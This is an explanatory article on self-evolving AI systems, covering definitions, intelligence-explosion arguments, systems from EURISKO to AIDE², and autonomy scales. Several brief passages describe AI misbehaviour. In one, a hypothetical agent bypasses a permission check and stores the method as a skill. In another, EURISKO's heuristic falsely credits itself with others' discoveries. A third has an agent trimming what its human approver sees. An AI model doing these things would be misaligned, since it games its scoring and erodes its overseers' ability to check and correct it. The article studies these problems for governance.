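# Self-evolving AI systems and why they are hard to govern

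## What a self-evolving AI system is

A self-evolving AI system repeatedly modifies itself and keeps the changes that its evaluator scores well. The evaluator may be a set of tests, a numerical metric or another model acting as judge. The system can change its instructions, the software around it or the trained model at its core, and no engineer has to write the changes. Working systems exist, and some autonomy scales, which rank AI systems by how independently they work, have self-modification as their highest level. One example is the six-level scale in *ARYA* (2026), a proposed AI architecture. Self-evolving systems matter to anyone who has to approve or regulate AI, because people usually check a system before using it, and a self-evolving system keeps changing afterwards.

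### The parts of an agent

The self-evolving systems that researchers now study are mostly agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can act towards a goal. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe one by two variables:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at time $t$, the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: prompts, memory, tools and control code. Some researchers call the scaffold a harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this term and also counts "skills" as a separate part. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached.

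Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent that a parcel never came. The control code combines the standing prompt, any stored notes about the customer and the new message into one text, and passes it to the model. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The control code runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer or proposes an action, such as issuing a refund. The model retains nothing between calls, so it relies on the scaffold for all its information about this customer. It can also act only through the scaffold.

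| Part | What it does | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any given text | The model's developer, by training |
| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions | Staff of the business that uses the agent |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | The agent adds entries; engineers write the rules for storing and retrieving them |
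| Tools | Let the model look things up and act, for example on an account | Software engineers |
| Control code | Assembles the text for the model, runs the tools, enforces limits | Software engineers |

In an ordinary product, then, people make nearly all the lasting changes, except those to memory, and they increasingly use AI to help. According to *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026), a human decides the overall design of today's computer systems, while a human and an agent together decide the implementation (the program code behind a fixed interface). AI help alone doesn't make a system self-evolving. When an engineer asks a coding agent for a patch, reads it and installs it, an AI wrote the code, but a person chose to adopt it, and the code usually belongs to a program other than the agent itself.

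### Lasting changes and passing ones

Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights or scaffold. The word "lasting" excludes learning within one conversation. If a customer gives an agent her new address, the agent can use it for the rest of the chat because the address is now part of the text the model receives. Ren and colleagues separate this temporary state from $\theta$ and $\Sigma$ because the system typically discards it when the task ends. Revising a draft is not self-modification either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats a model that rereads its draft and corrects an error as different in kind from an agent that rewrites its own codebase, although researchers call both "self-improving".

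Memory blurs this line. A note that the agent saves for later sessions outlives the conversation, so saving it is a small self-modification, and even small ones can matter. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer and saves nothing. The other stores the method as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may then learn the shortcut too.

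The definition also requires that the system itself make the change, which excludes retraining by engineers. A developer who gathers new data, trains the model on it and releases the result changes the weights permanently, but people chose the data and the timing. The training algorithm can be the same in both cases. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) therefore defines self-evolution by where the autonomy lies. An update counts if it comes from the agent's own experience or feedback, it persistently changes the agent's behaviour, and the agent has some means of starting its own learning. The survey applies these criteria loosely, because it treats evolution with no human intervention as more an aspiration than the norm, and it includes a range of cases from "proto-evolution" upwards. The difference from ordinary engineering is therefore a matter of degree, and a vendor's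 use of the word "self-evolving" is weak evidence of how much a system changes itself.

A single self-modification does not make a self-evolving system either. That takes a loop, which Zhou and colleagues break into three functions:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = R\big(\mathcal{A}_t,\; F(P(\mathcal{A}_t))\big)$$

$P$ takes the current system and generates a candidate, such as the same agent with one prompt rewritten. $F$ evaluates the candidate and returns it with feedback, such as a test score. $R$ uses the feedback to select what to keep, and the result becomes the system for the next round, where it both does the work and is the starting point for new candidates. The formula does not guarantee that $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$ is better than $\mathcal{A}_t$ in any respect that the feedback leaves out. Gong and colleagues likewise say that their own, similar formula does not assume that an accepted change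 improves either capability or safety.

### An agent that rewrites itself every night

In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent, and a person approves every action it takes on a customer's account, such as a refund or a change of address. Each night the agent reviews the day's conversations, writes new versions of its prompts, tools and control code, tests them and installs the best. Its weights stay fixed, so in the notation above $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, while $\Sigma_{t+1}$ differs from $\Sigma_t$.

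Keeping a model's weights fixed has some advantages. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to a scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights, and people can inspect them because they take the form of explicit text and code. But Ren and colleagues also note that scaffold changes can alter an agent's behaviour substantially. Even if the retailer's model stays the same, a new tool may let the agent take an action it could not take the day before, and new control code may drop a limit that the old code enforced.

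### Good's argument and seed AI

Recursive self-improvement is a narrower kind of self-modification, in which improvements also make the system better at finding further improvements. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". His counterexample is a program that optimises other programs for speed and is applied to its own source code. It becomes more efficient but not a more capable optimiser. In his illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero.

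*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a practical test: whether a retained modification changes how the system produces its next improvement. For the customer-service agent, the answer depends on which files the nightly job may edit. If the editable control code includes the routine that drafts new variants, one night's change can make the next night's search more productive. If the job can't edit that routine, the agent may get better at customer service for years without getting better at rewriting itself. The test is slightly weaker than the definition, because a change that makes the improvement routine worse would still pass.

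The thought that such a process might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in the reasoning that Good's short passage leaves implicit. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
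2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a better machine than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to each machine after that.
5. Therefore, if each machine does what it is capable of, there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

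Chalmers says that this assumes intelligence can be compared between systems and that nothing, such as a disaster, disinclination or active prevention, stops the machines from using their abilities. Yampolskiy identifies a further assumption in Chalmers's treatment, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. This assumption seems to be the most important, but in his passage Good gives no reason to believe it and simply calls the explosion unquestionable. Where it fails, as in the self-optimising program, improvement continues for a few rounds and then stops. The philosopher Thorstad criticises the hypothesis but notes that it has many defenders, including Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

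*AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (2012, posting as lukeprog), traces the argument to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959, and a precursor of it to John von Neumann's 1949 lectures on automata that build more complex automata. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Short quotations tend to omit this condition, but the book site Bookmate has the longer version.

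Good's machines design successors but need not edit themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets him as describing a feedback process in technological development that can involve people, AI agents and computing infrastructure together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" in this wide sense, for AI that speeds up its own research and development. A laboratory can improve recursively in this sense even if none of its programs ever edits its own code. The customer-service agent, by contrast, edits its own code every night but contributes nothing to AI research.

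*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is a clearer source for the idea of one system that reworks its own design. It describes a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself, including its architecture, and to improve recursively. Yudkowsky calls self-improvement strong if it makes the improver smarter and weak if it doesn't. His example of weak self-improvement is human culture, which grew at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, while the brains doing the work stayed essentially the same. A seed AI, by contrast, would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements. By this standard, the customer-service agent is mostly a weak self-improver, because the model that does the rewriting never changes, although a better scaffold may help the agent use that model more effectively.

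Yudkowsky expected that a seed AI would need considerable general intelligence before it could improve itself much, and that human programmers would do most of the improving in the early stages. Today's agents start with a good deal of ability, in weights that a developer trained. In July 2026, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) judged that no deployed system had convincingly improved itself recursively in the strong sense. Some research prototypes can edit their own improvement procedure, so the main open question is whether the gains keep producing further gains.

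### The tested system and the running system

Self-modification makes oversight harder long before any intelligence explosion. Oversight is people's ability to understand, approve, stop and reverse what a system does or becomes. Most of it depends on the usually unstated assumption that the system in use is the one people tested. Findings from a developer's pre-release tests, a buyer's trial or an auditor's report stay useful as long as the system stays the same. Conventional software changes too, but its maintainers decide when to release an update and can test it first.

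A system that installs its own changes breaks that link. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a guarantee verified at time $t$ covers only the version $W_t$, while users may already be dealing with $W_{t+k}$. A month after the retailer accepts its customer-service agent, as many as thirty rewrites may separate the agent in service from the one in the acceptance report, even if every rewrite was small. The paper concludes that no static checkpoint can support lasting trust and that verification has to continue while the system runs. It is right that such a system has no meaningful final version, but an agent that changes only at night has one definite version each day, and somebody could test every one of them.

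The agent already tests every variant, but only to pick a winner. A test of how quickly a variant closes complaints gives no information about whether it still follows the refund policy. Adding more tests helps up to a point. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) constructs a sequence of machines in which the machine at stage $t$ passes every test in a finite set numbered no higher than $t$, but violates the requirement on case $t+1$. An unbroken run of passes therefore cannot, by itself, prove a changing system safe. This is not an argument against testing, since according to the paper such a sequence should not be expected to arise by accident.

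The retailer still has a person approve every action on an account, but this control doesn't cover the agent's revisions to itself. Tan uses the term "revision authority" for the power to change how a system makes decisions, as distinct from the power to make them. In the example, the person has the final say over each refund, while the agent has revision authority over most of what leads up to it: which complaints turn into refund proposals, how a tool calculates the amount, and what the approver's summary contains. Suppose one night's tests favour a variant whose summaries leave out a customer's earlier refund claims, because shorter summaries speed up approvals. The agent installs it without anyone's approval. The next morning, the person goes on approving refunds with less information than the day before.

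## How current systems rewrite themselves

Self-evolving systems differ in what they edit, but nearly all of them run the same loop. For the retailer's customer-service agent, one night's pass might go like this:

1. **Propose a change.** The agent reads the day's conversations and drafts an edit, such as a new tool that looks up where a parcel is.
2. **Build the variant.** It copies its own code, applies the edit to the copy and checks that the copy runs.
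3. **Score the variant.** The evaluator runs the copy on a set of old complaints and returns a number.
4. **Keep or discard it.** A selection rule compares that number with the scores of other versions.
5. **Repeat**, starting from whatever the rule kept.

In the earlier notation, steps 1 and 2 make up $P$, step 3 is $F$ and step 4 is $R$. Researchers had a working version of this loop decades before language models.

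### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived the program EURISKO in 1976 to fix a weakness in his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM used several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to combine and alter mathematical concepts. Starting from 115 concepts in set theory, it arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. But after its first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat concluded that his heuristics suited sets but not the number theory AM had moved into, and AM had no way to change them.

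EURISKO stored each heuristic the way it stored any other concept, as a record with labelled slots, so heuristics could operate on heuristics. A slot called Worth held a number up to 1,000 that rose or fell with the concept's usefulness. Another, My Creator, held the name of the person or heuristic that had produced the concept.

Proposing sensible changes was the hard part. Lenat (1983) recounts in *EURISKO* that the program at first made small edits to heuristics written as blocks of code, and the results were almost always useless. He then split each heuristic across dozens of slots, and a small edit usually produced a different rule that still made sense. Today's systems don't need this special notation because a language model can propose meaningful edits to ordinary code.

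EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat ran the program each night, and in the morning he read the results, encouraged the promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. After some 10,000 simulated battles, the program had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. This fleet easily won the 1981 championship, and EURISKO won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat attributed 60% of the first win to himself and 40% to the program, so a person was doing much of the selecting.

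In one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly created heuristic kept rising. According to Johnson, the heuristic did nothing except find the new concepts with the highest Worth and write its own name into their My Creator slots, so it was credited with what other heuristics had found. It could do this because heuristics could edit the memory that held the records behind the scores.

The program could also edit its own control code, the loop that picked each task and applied the heuristics. Lenat reports that these edits always led to bugs, which he attributed to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming.

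### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models are now good at programming, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses that ability. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with test results and adds an evolving population of versions.

They began with one simple coding agent, made of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent's scaffold is itself a body of code, so improving the agent is a coding task like any other. Each iteration then runs as follows:

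1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent's test logs go into a diagnosis that ends in a description of one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this description as a task and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
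4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the top performers go on to 200 in total.
5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last rule lets the system use the archive to continue lines of development that start badly, as well as to restore earlier versions. The customer-service agent loses those lines because it installs the best variant each night and builds on that one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their own parents.

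After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks tried from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For the Polyglot tests, the agents ran on a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are useful for comparing the agents before and after but are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks that guided selection, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, which overstates the gain by 7.5 percentage points. The SWE-bench figures come from a subset used during the search, so they may be inflated in the same way.

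The changes were the sort a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single string instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. These changes also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. The changes transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than from Polyglot to SWE-bench. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

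Two control experiments each removed one part of the design. In one, the original agent had to write every modification, and gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and a single bad change made later progress harder.

Ren and colleagues describe several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a parent by how its whole line of descendants performs. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, has no separate improvement phase and rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. A customer-service agent built that way would no longer have a single version each day that someone could test.

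### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine benefits from being tested on coding, the same skill it needs to rewrite itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this overlap is rare outside coding. An agent that got better at writing poetry or calming angry customers would not get better at editing its own code. They also note that the routine that determined what the Darwin Gödel Machine changed next was written by hand, and the system could not edit it.

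A hyperagent is a single program containing two agents. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive and parent selection work much as before.

On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The researchers then ran them on two other kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. On test tasks the system had never used, the median score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot.

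The rise from zero in paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format and every one counted as a failure. A coin toss would score about 0.5. Better comparisons are an existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.630, and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks, which scored 0.590. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant, though they did not need people to adapt them to the tasks.

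To find out whether a hyperagent also gets better at improving, the researchers defined a measure called improvement@k. It takes a meta agent $M$ and a starting task agent $A$, and lets $M$ produce up to $k$ new task agents:

$$\text{imp@}k = s(A^{*}_{k}) - s(A)$$

Here $s$ is the score on test tasks, and $A^{*}_{k}$ is the new agent that did best on a separate validation set. $M$ stays fixed, so the measure captures how good $M$ is at improving other agents.

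Researchers took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and used them for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With $k = 50$, the original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0, and the evolved hyperagents achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Most of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, the procedure for making changes, which had acquired a log of scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. According to one stored note, generation 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

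This is the best evidence among these systems that self-modification can improve the improver. However, part of the 0.630 comes from fixing the first maths grader's output format, which had made it score zero. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents ended at 0.640 and runs that began from scratch ended at 0.610, which was not a significant difference. An evolved procedure seems to save time, but the experiment doesn't show that it leads to a better final result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

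### SEAL

All the language-model systems so far leave the weights alone. SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, changes them. Given a new passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit": training material based on the passage or, in another experiment, instructions for how to train. Ordinary fine-tuning then applies it:

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

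Here $SE$ is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the given text more likely. The evaluator tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. In the basic scheme, a self-edit earns a reward of 1 if $\theta'$ does better than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The outer loop then trains the original model on the self-edits that earned a reward, so that it writes more like them. During this training, the trial weights $\theta'$ are used only for scoring, and the next round starts from a model that is better at writing its own training material.

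The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. Before any update, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only slightly, to 33.5%. Adding the model's own list of the passage's implications raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop, the model's improved lists raised it to 47.0%. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

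In a second experiment, an even smaller model had to solve visual puzzles. It chose from a menu of ways to vary its training examples and settings. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings, and the model solved all eight with a configuration designed by people.

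Further rounds brought diminishing returns in the main experiment. Applying self-edits one after another also caused forgetting, with the model's answers about earlier passages gradually getting worse as it learned new ones. The model also had little freedom in how it changed itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, whereas SEAL's model fills in a fixed template and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

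### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, apply the loop to an agent that does AI research. Such an agent writes a program, runs it, reads the score and decides which attempt to build on. Their system, AIDE², has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a machine-learning model, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. To grade an agent, the system scores its submitted solution to each task on private data and averages the scores. The inner agent sees only a separate public score while it works, so it can't directly optimise its grade. Every candidate gets the same budget, so a higher grade has to come from spending the money better.

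In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent.

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every fifth step it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also gives the model a short summary instead of the full history of attempts, which made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Some of the accumulated code contributes nothing. For example, one rule meant to guard against lucky high scores never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it. They describe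 the evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and can't say which components produce the gains.

During the eight-day run, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite, and it improved a simpler agent of similar design rather than itself, so the word "recursive" in the paper's title needs a qualification. In a separate experiment, which they call an ignition test, the researchers put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, against 40 for the other, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs and they varied so much. The AIDE² results show that one agent can improve another over many steps, but not yet that each improvement makes the next one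 easier to find.

### What people still fix

None of the four recent systems chose its own goal or the standard for judging its changes.

| System | Goal | Evaluator | Computing budget | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Solve more coding tasks | Two public coding benchmarks | 80 iterations; about two weeks on SWE-bench | Fixed commercial models |
| Hyperagents | Do better at coding, paper review, robot rewards or maths grading | Researchers' task sets and scoring rules | 80 to 200 iterations in the main runs | Fixed commercial models |
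| SEAL | Absorb new passages; solve puzzles | Questions or puzzles with known answers | Two rounds of 50 passages in the main experiment | People choose the starting model; its weights then change |
| AIDE² | Get better results on AI research tasks | Private scores on three families of tasks | Fixed dollars per task; eight days in the main run | One fixed model for each loop |

People also set the rule that decides which versions survive or reproduce, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report early experiments in which hyperagents could change how the system picks parents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls this kind of system "bounded" because it improves against a fixed outside standard. An open-ended system would also rewrite the standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey, which date from 2024 to 2026, study bounded systems. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic shows one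 reason to be cautious about open-ended systems.

A self-modifying agent can change how its work is scored even when people intend to keep the evaluator unchanged. In AIDE², one task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The patch repaired a real fault, but it also shows that the agent's code could alter the scoring of its own work.

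### Whether the gains continue

The published runs are too short to show whether improvement would continue. SEAL's improvement slowed after two rounds. AIDE² accepted its last rewrite at step 85, with 14 steps remaining. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would bring further gains.

There is a general argument that such gains must shrink under certain conditions. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) set it out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. Suppose $V(z_0)$ is the quality of the starting version, $B$ is the best quality the agent can reach with the changes open to it, and each round $t$ adds an expected gain of at least $\eta_t$. Then

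$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0)$$

An agent's total gain can't exceed the difference between its starting score and its ceiling. If it starts by solving 50% of its tasks and its ceiling is 80%, it can gain at most 30 points, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must eventually approach zero. It could keep gaining some minimum amount every round only if the ceiling kept rising, which would require the set of changes within its reach to keep growing.

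What makes that set grow is controversial. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a system can enlarge it without changing the model. For example, an agent can write a script for running tests in isolation and keep it, which lets the agent check patches that it could not check before. They assume that fixed weights still impose some final limit, but a system might improve faster for a while before reaching it. If they are right, a retailer that confirmed every morning that its agent's weights were unchanged would learn little about whether the agent had stopped improving.

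The inequality is elementary, and the researchers checked the algebra by computer. Its weakness is that it assumes a maximum score. A benchmark percentage can't exceed 100, so gains on it must shrink even if the agent's set of possible changes keeps growing. A flattening benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence that the set is fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal might have no maximum, in which case the argument for a ceiling would fail.

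In one experiment, an agent had four rounds to write and revise a fix for each of 55 real software issues in a benchmark. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over the three rounds of revision. With the weaker Claude Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033. Part of this decline comes from the set-up, because the agent stopped working on an issue once its fix passed. Solved issues then added zeros to the average, and the issues still open were the harder ones.

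The production data cover 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines added and deleted per commit fell as the session went on. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. In a simple model of the decline, each commit was about 0.77 times the size of the previous one in the AI-assisted sessions and 0.86 times in the human sessions. People generally make big changes first and polish afterwards, which would produce this pattern whether or not the set of reachable changes was fixed. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their evidence as descriptive.

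Both datasets are also limited as evidence about self-evolving systems because they follow agents and programmers revising software, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² revise agents. An agent that revises a patch for four rounds still has the same scaffold afterward.

Running more agents in parallel doesn't obviously help either. Picking the best answer from several agents can't exceed what the best agent could achieve alone. A majority vote could, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. When the researchers pooled 30 runs from one family of models, a majority of runs failed on 23 of the 55 issues, and some issues went unsolved in every run.

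Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could separate the explanations by keeping the model fixed and varying only the scaffold. It would compare an agent with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. For each, they would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If their hypothesis is right, the first three should level off, with better tools giving a higher plateau, and only the agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise its plateau during a run. If all four solve the same share of tasks at least once, rewriting the scaffold does not extend what the model can solve, at least with these tools.

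## Where existing autonomy scales place self-modification

Autonomy scales can help someone decide how closely to supervise an agent, but published scales disagree about where a self-modifying agent belongs. Most rank an agent by how much people take part in its work. Others put self-modification, or something close to it such as writing new code or choosing new goals, at the top level. The retailer's customer-service agent ranks low on some scales because a person must approve every action it takes on an account, but it ranks at the top of others because it rewrites itself every night.

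### Scales of human involvement

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At the top, the computer acts with the person out of the loop. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, use a shorter list of the same kind and call what it measures "automation":

1. The machine suggests options and a person decides.
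2. The machine acts after a person approves.
3. The machine acts unless a person vetoes.
4. The machine acts and then informs a person.
5. The machine acts without informing anyone.

A machine's level on this list depends only on the person's role in each decision, so changes to the machine's code don't affect its level unless they change that role.

J3016, a standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers, applies the same idea to vehicles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 4 it drives itself under specific conditions, and at Level 5 under all conditions. The levels don't depend on whether the car changes its own software. Simmler and Frischknecht make a similar point with two self-driving cars.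 One follows fixed rules, so the same information always leads to the same output, while the other learns on the road and exchanges data with other systems. Both are fully automated if neither needs a driver.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt J3016 to AI agents by replacing the driver with a "principal", meaning whoever directs the agent. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.5 it is "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control", which they consider undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned. Besides autonomy, they rate an agent's efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), generality and goal complexity. Self-modification appears under goal complexity. At the top level, GC.5, an agent can generate its own goals without limit, and in a footnote they describe such a goal system as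 self-modifying. Because autonomy and goal complexity are rated separately, an agent could in theory reach GC.5 while its principal supervised it closely.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) also treats autonomy separately from ability. Its main scale ranks AI systems by performance and generality. A second scale, which Lassiter and Bent (2026) reproduce in *Defining AI Agents*, describes the AI's role as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent, where "agent" means "fully autonomous AI". According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, greater ability makes new ways of working with AI possible, but it doesn't determine which one people choose.

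Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. At the top level, the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give the agent input or change its course. They suggest that someone might build such an agent because the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, or because the agent works in a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world.

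None of the five levels depends on self-modification. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with one agent whose model, tools and environment stay the same at every level, so they hold constant some of the things that a self-evolving system changes. They also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might qualify for a quicker process. The retailer's agent can change its prompts and tools every night, and each night's changes could invalidate its certificate.

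*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for them. Its five levels run from "hands on" to "mind off". The upper levels replace supervision of the running agent with rules set in advance, and finally with delegated authority. Assigning a level involves examining the whole system, including its scaffold, so the retailer would have reason to reassess the agent's level after its scaffold is rewritten.

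### Definitions and scales that reach self-modification

Official definitions of autonomy set very different requirements. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms, requires much more. It defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" with no outside intervention, control or oversight, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). A driverless taxi meets the EU's wording but not the ISO definition, because it can't change its own purpose from carrying passengers to delivering goods.

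Changing a goal is different from modifying a system. An agent could rewrite all its code and keep pursuing the same goal in the same domain. But if the goal is a sentence in the agent's prompt, one small edit could change it.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the model "creates & executes new code". The paper also lists who is in control at each level. At the fourth, people decide what functions exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, only the system is listed. The retailer's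 agent gives itself new functions at night, so this scale comes close to grading who may change the system.

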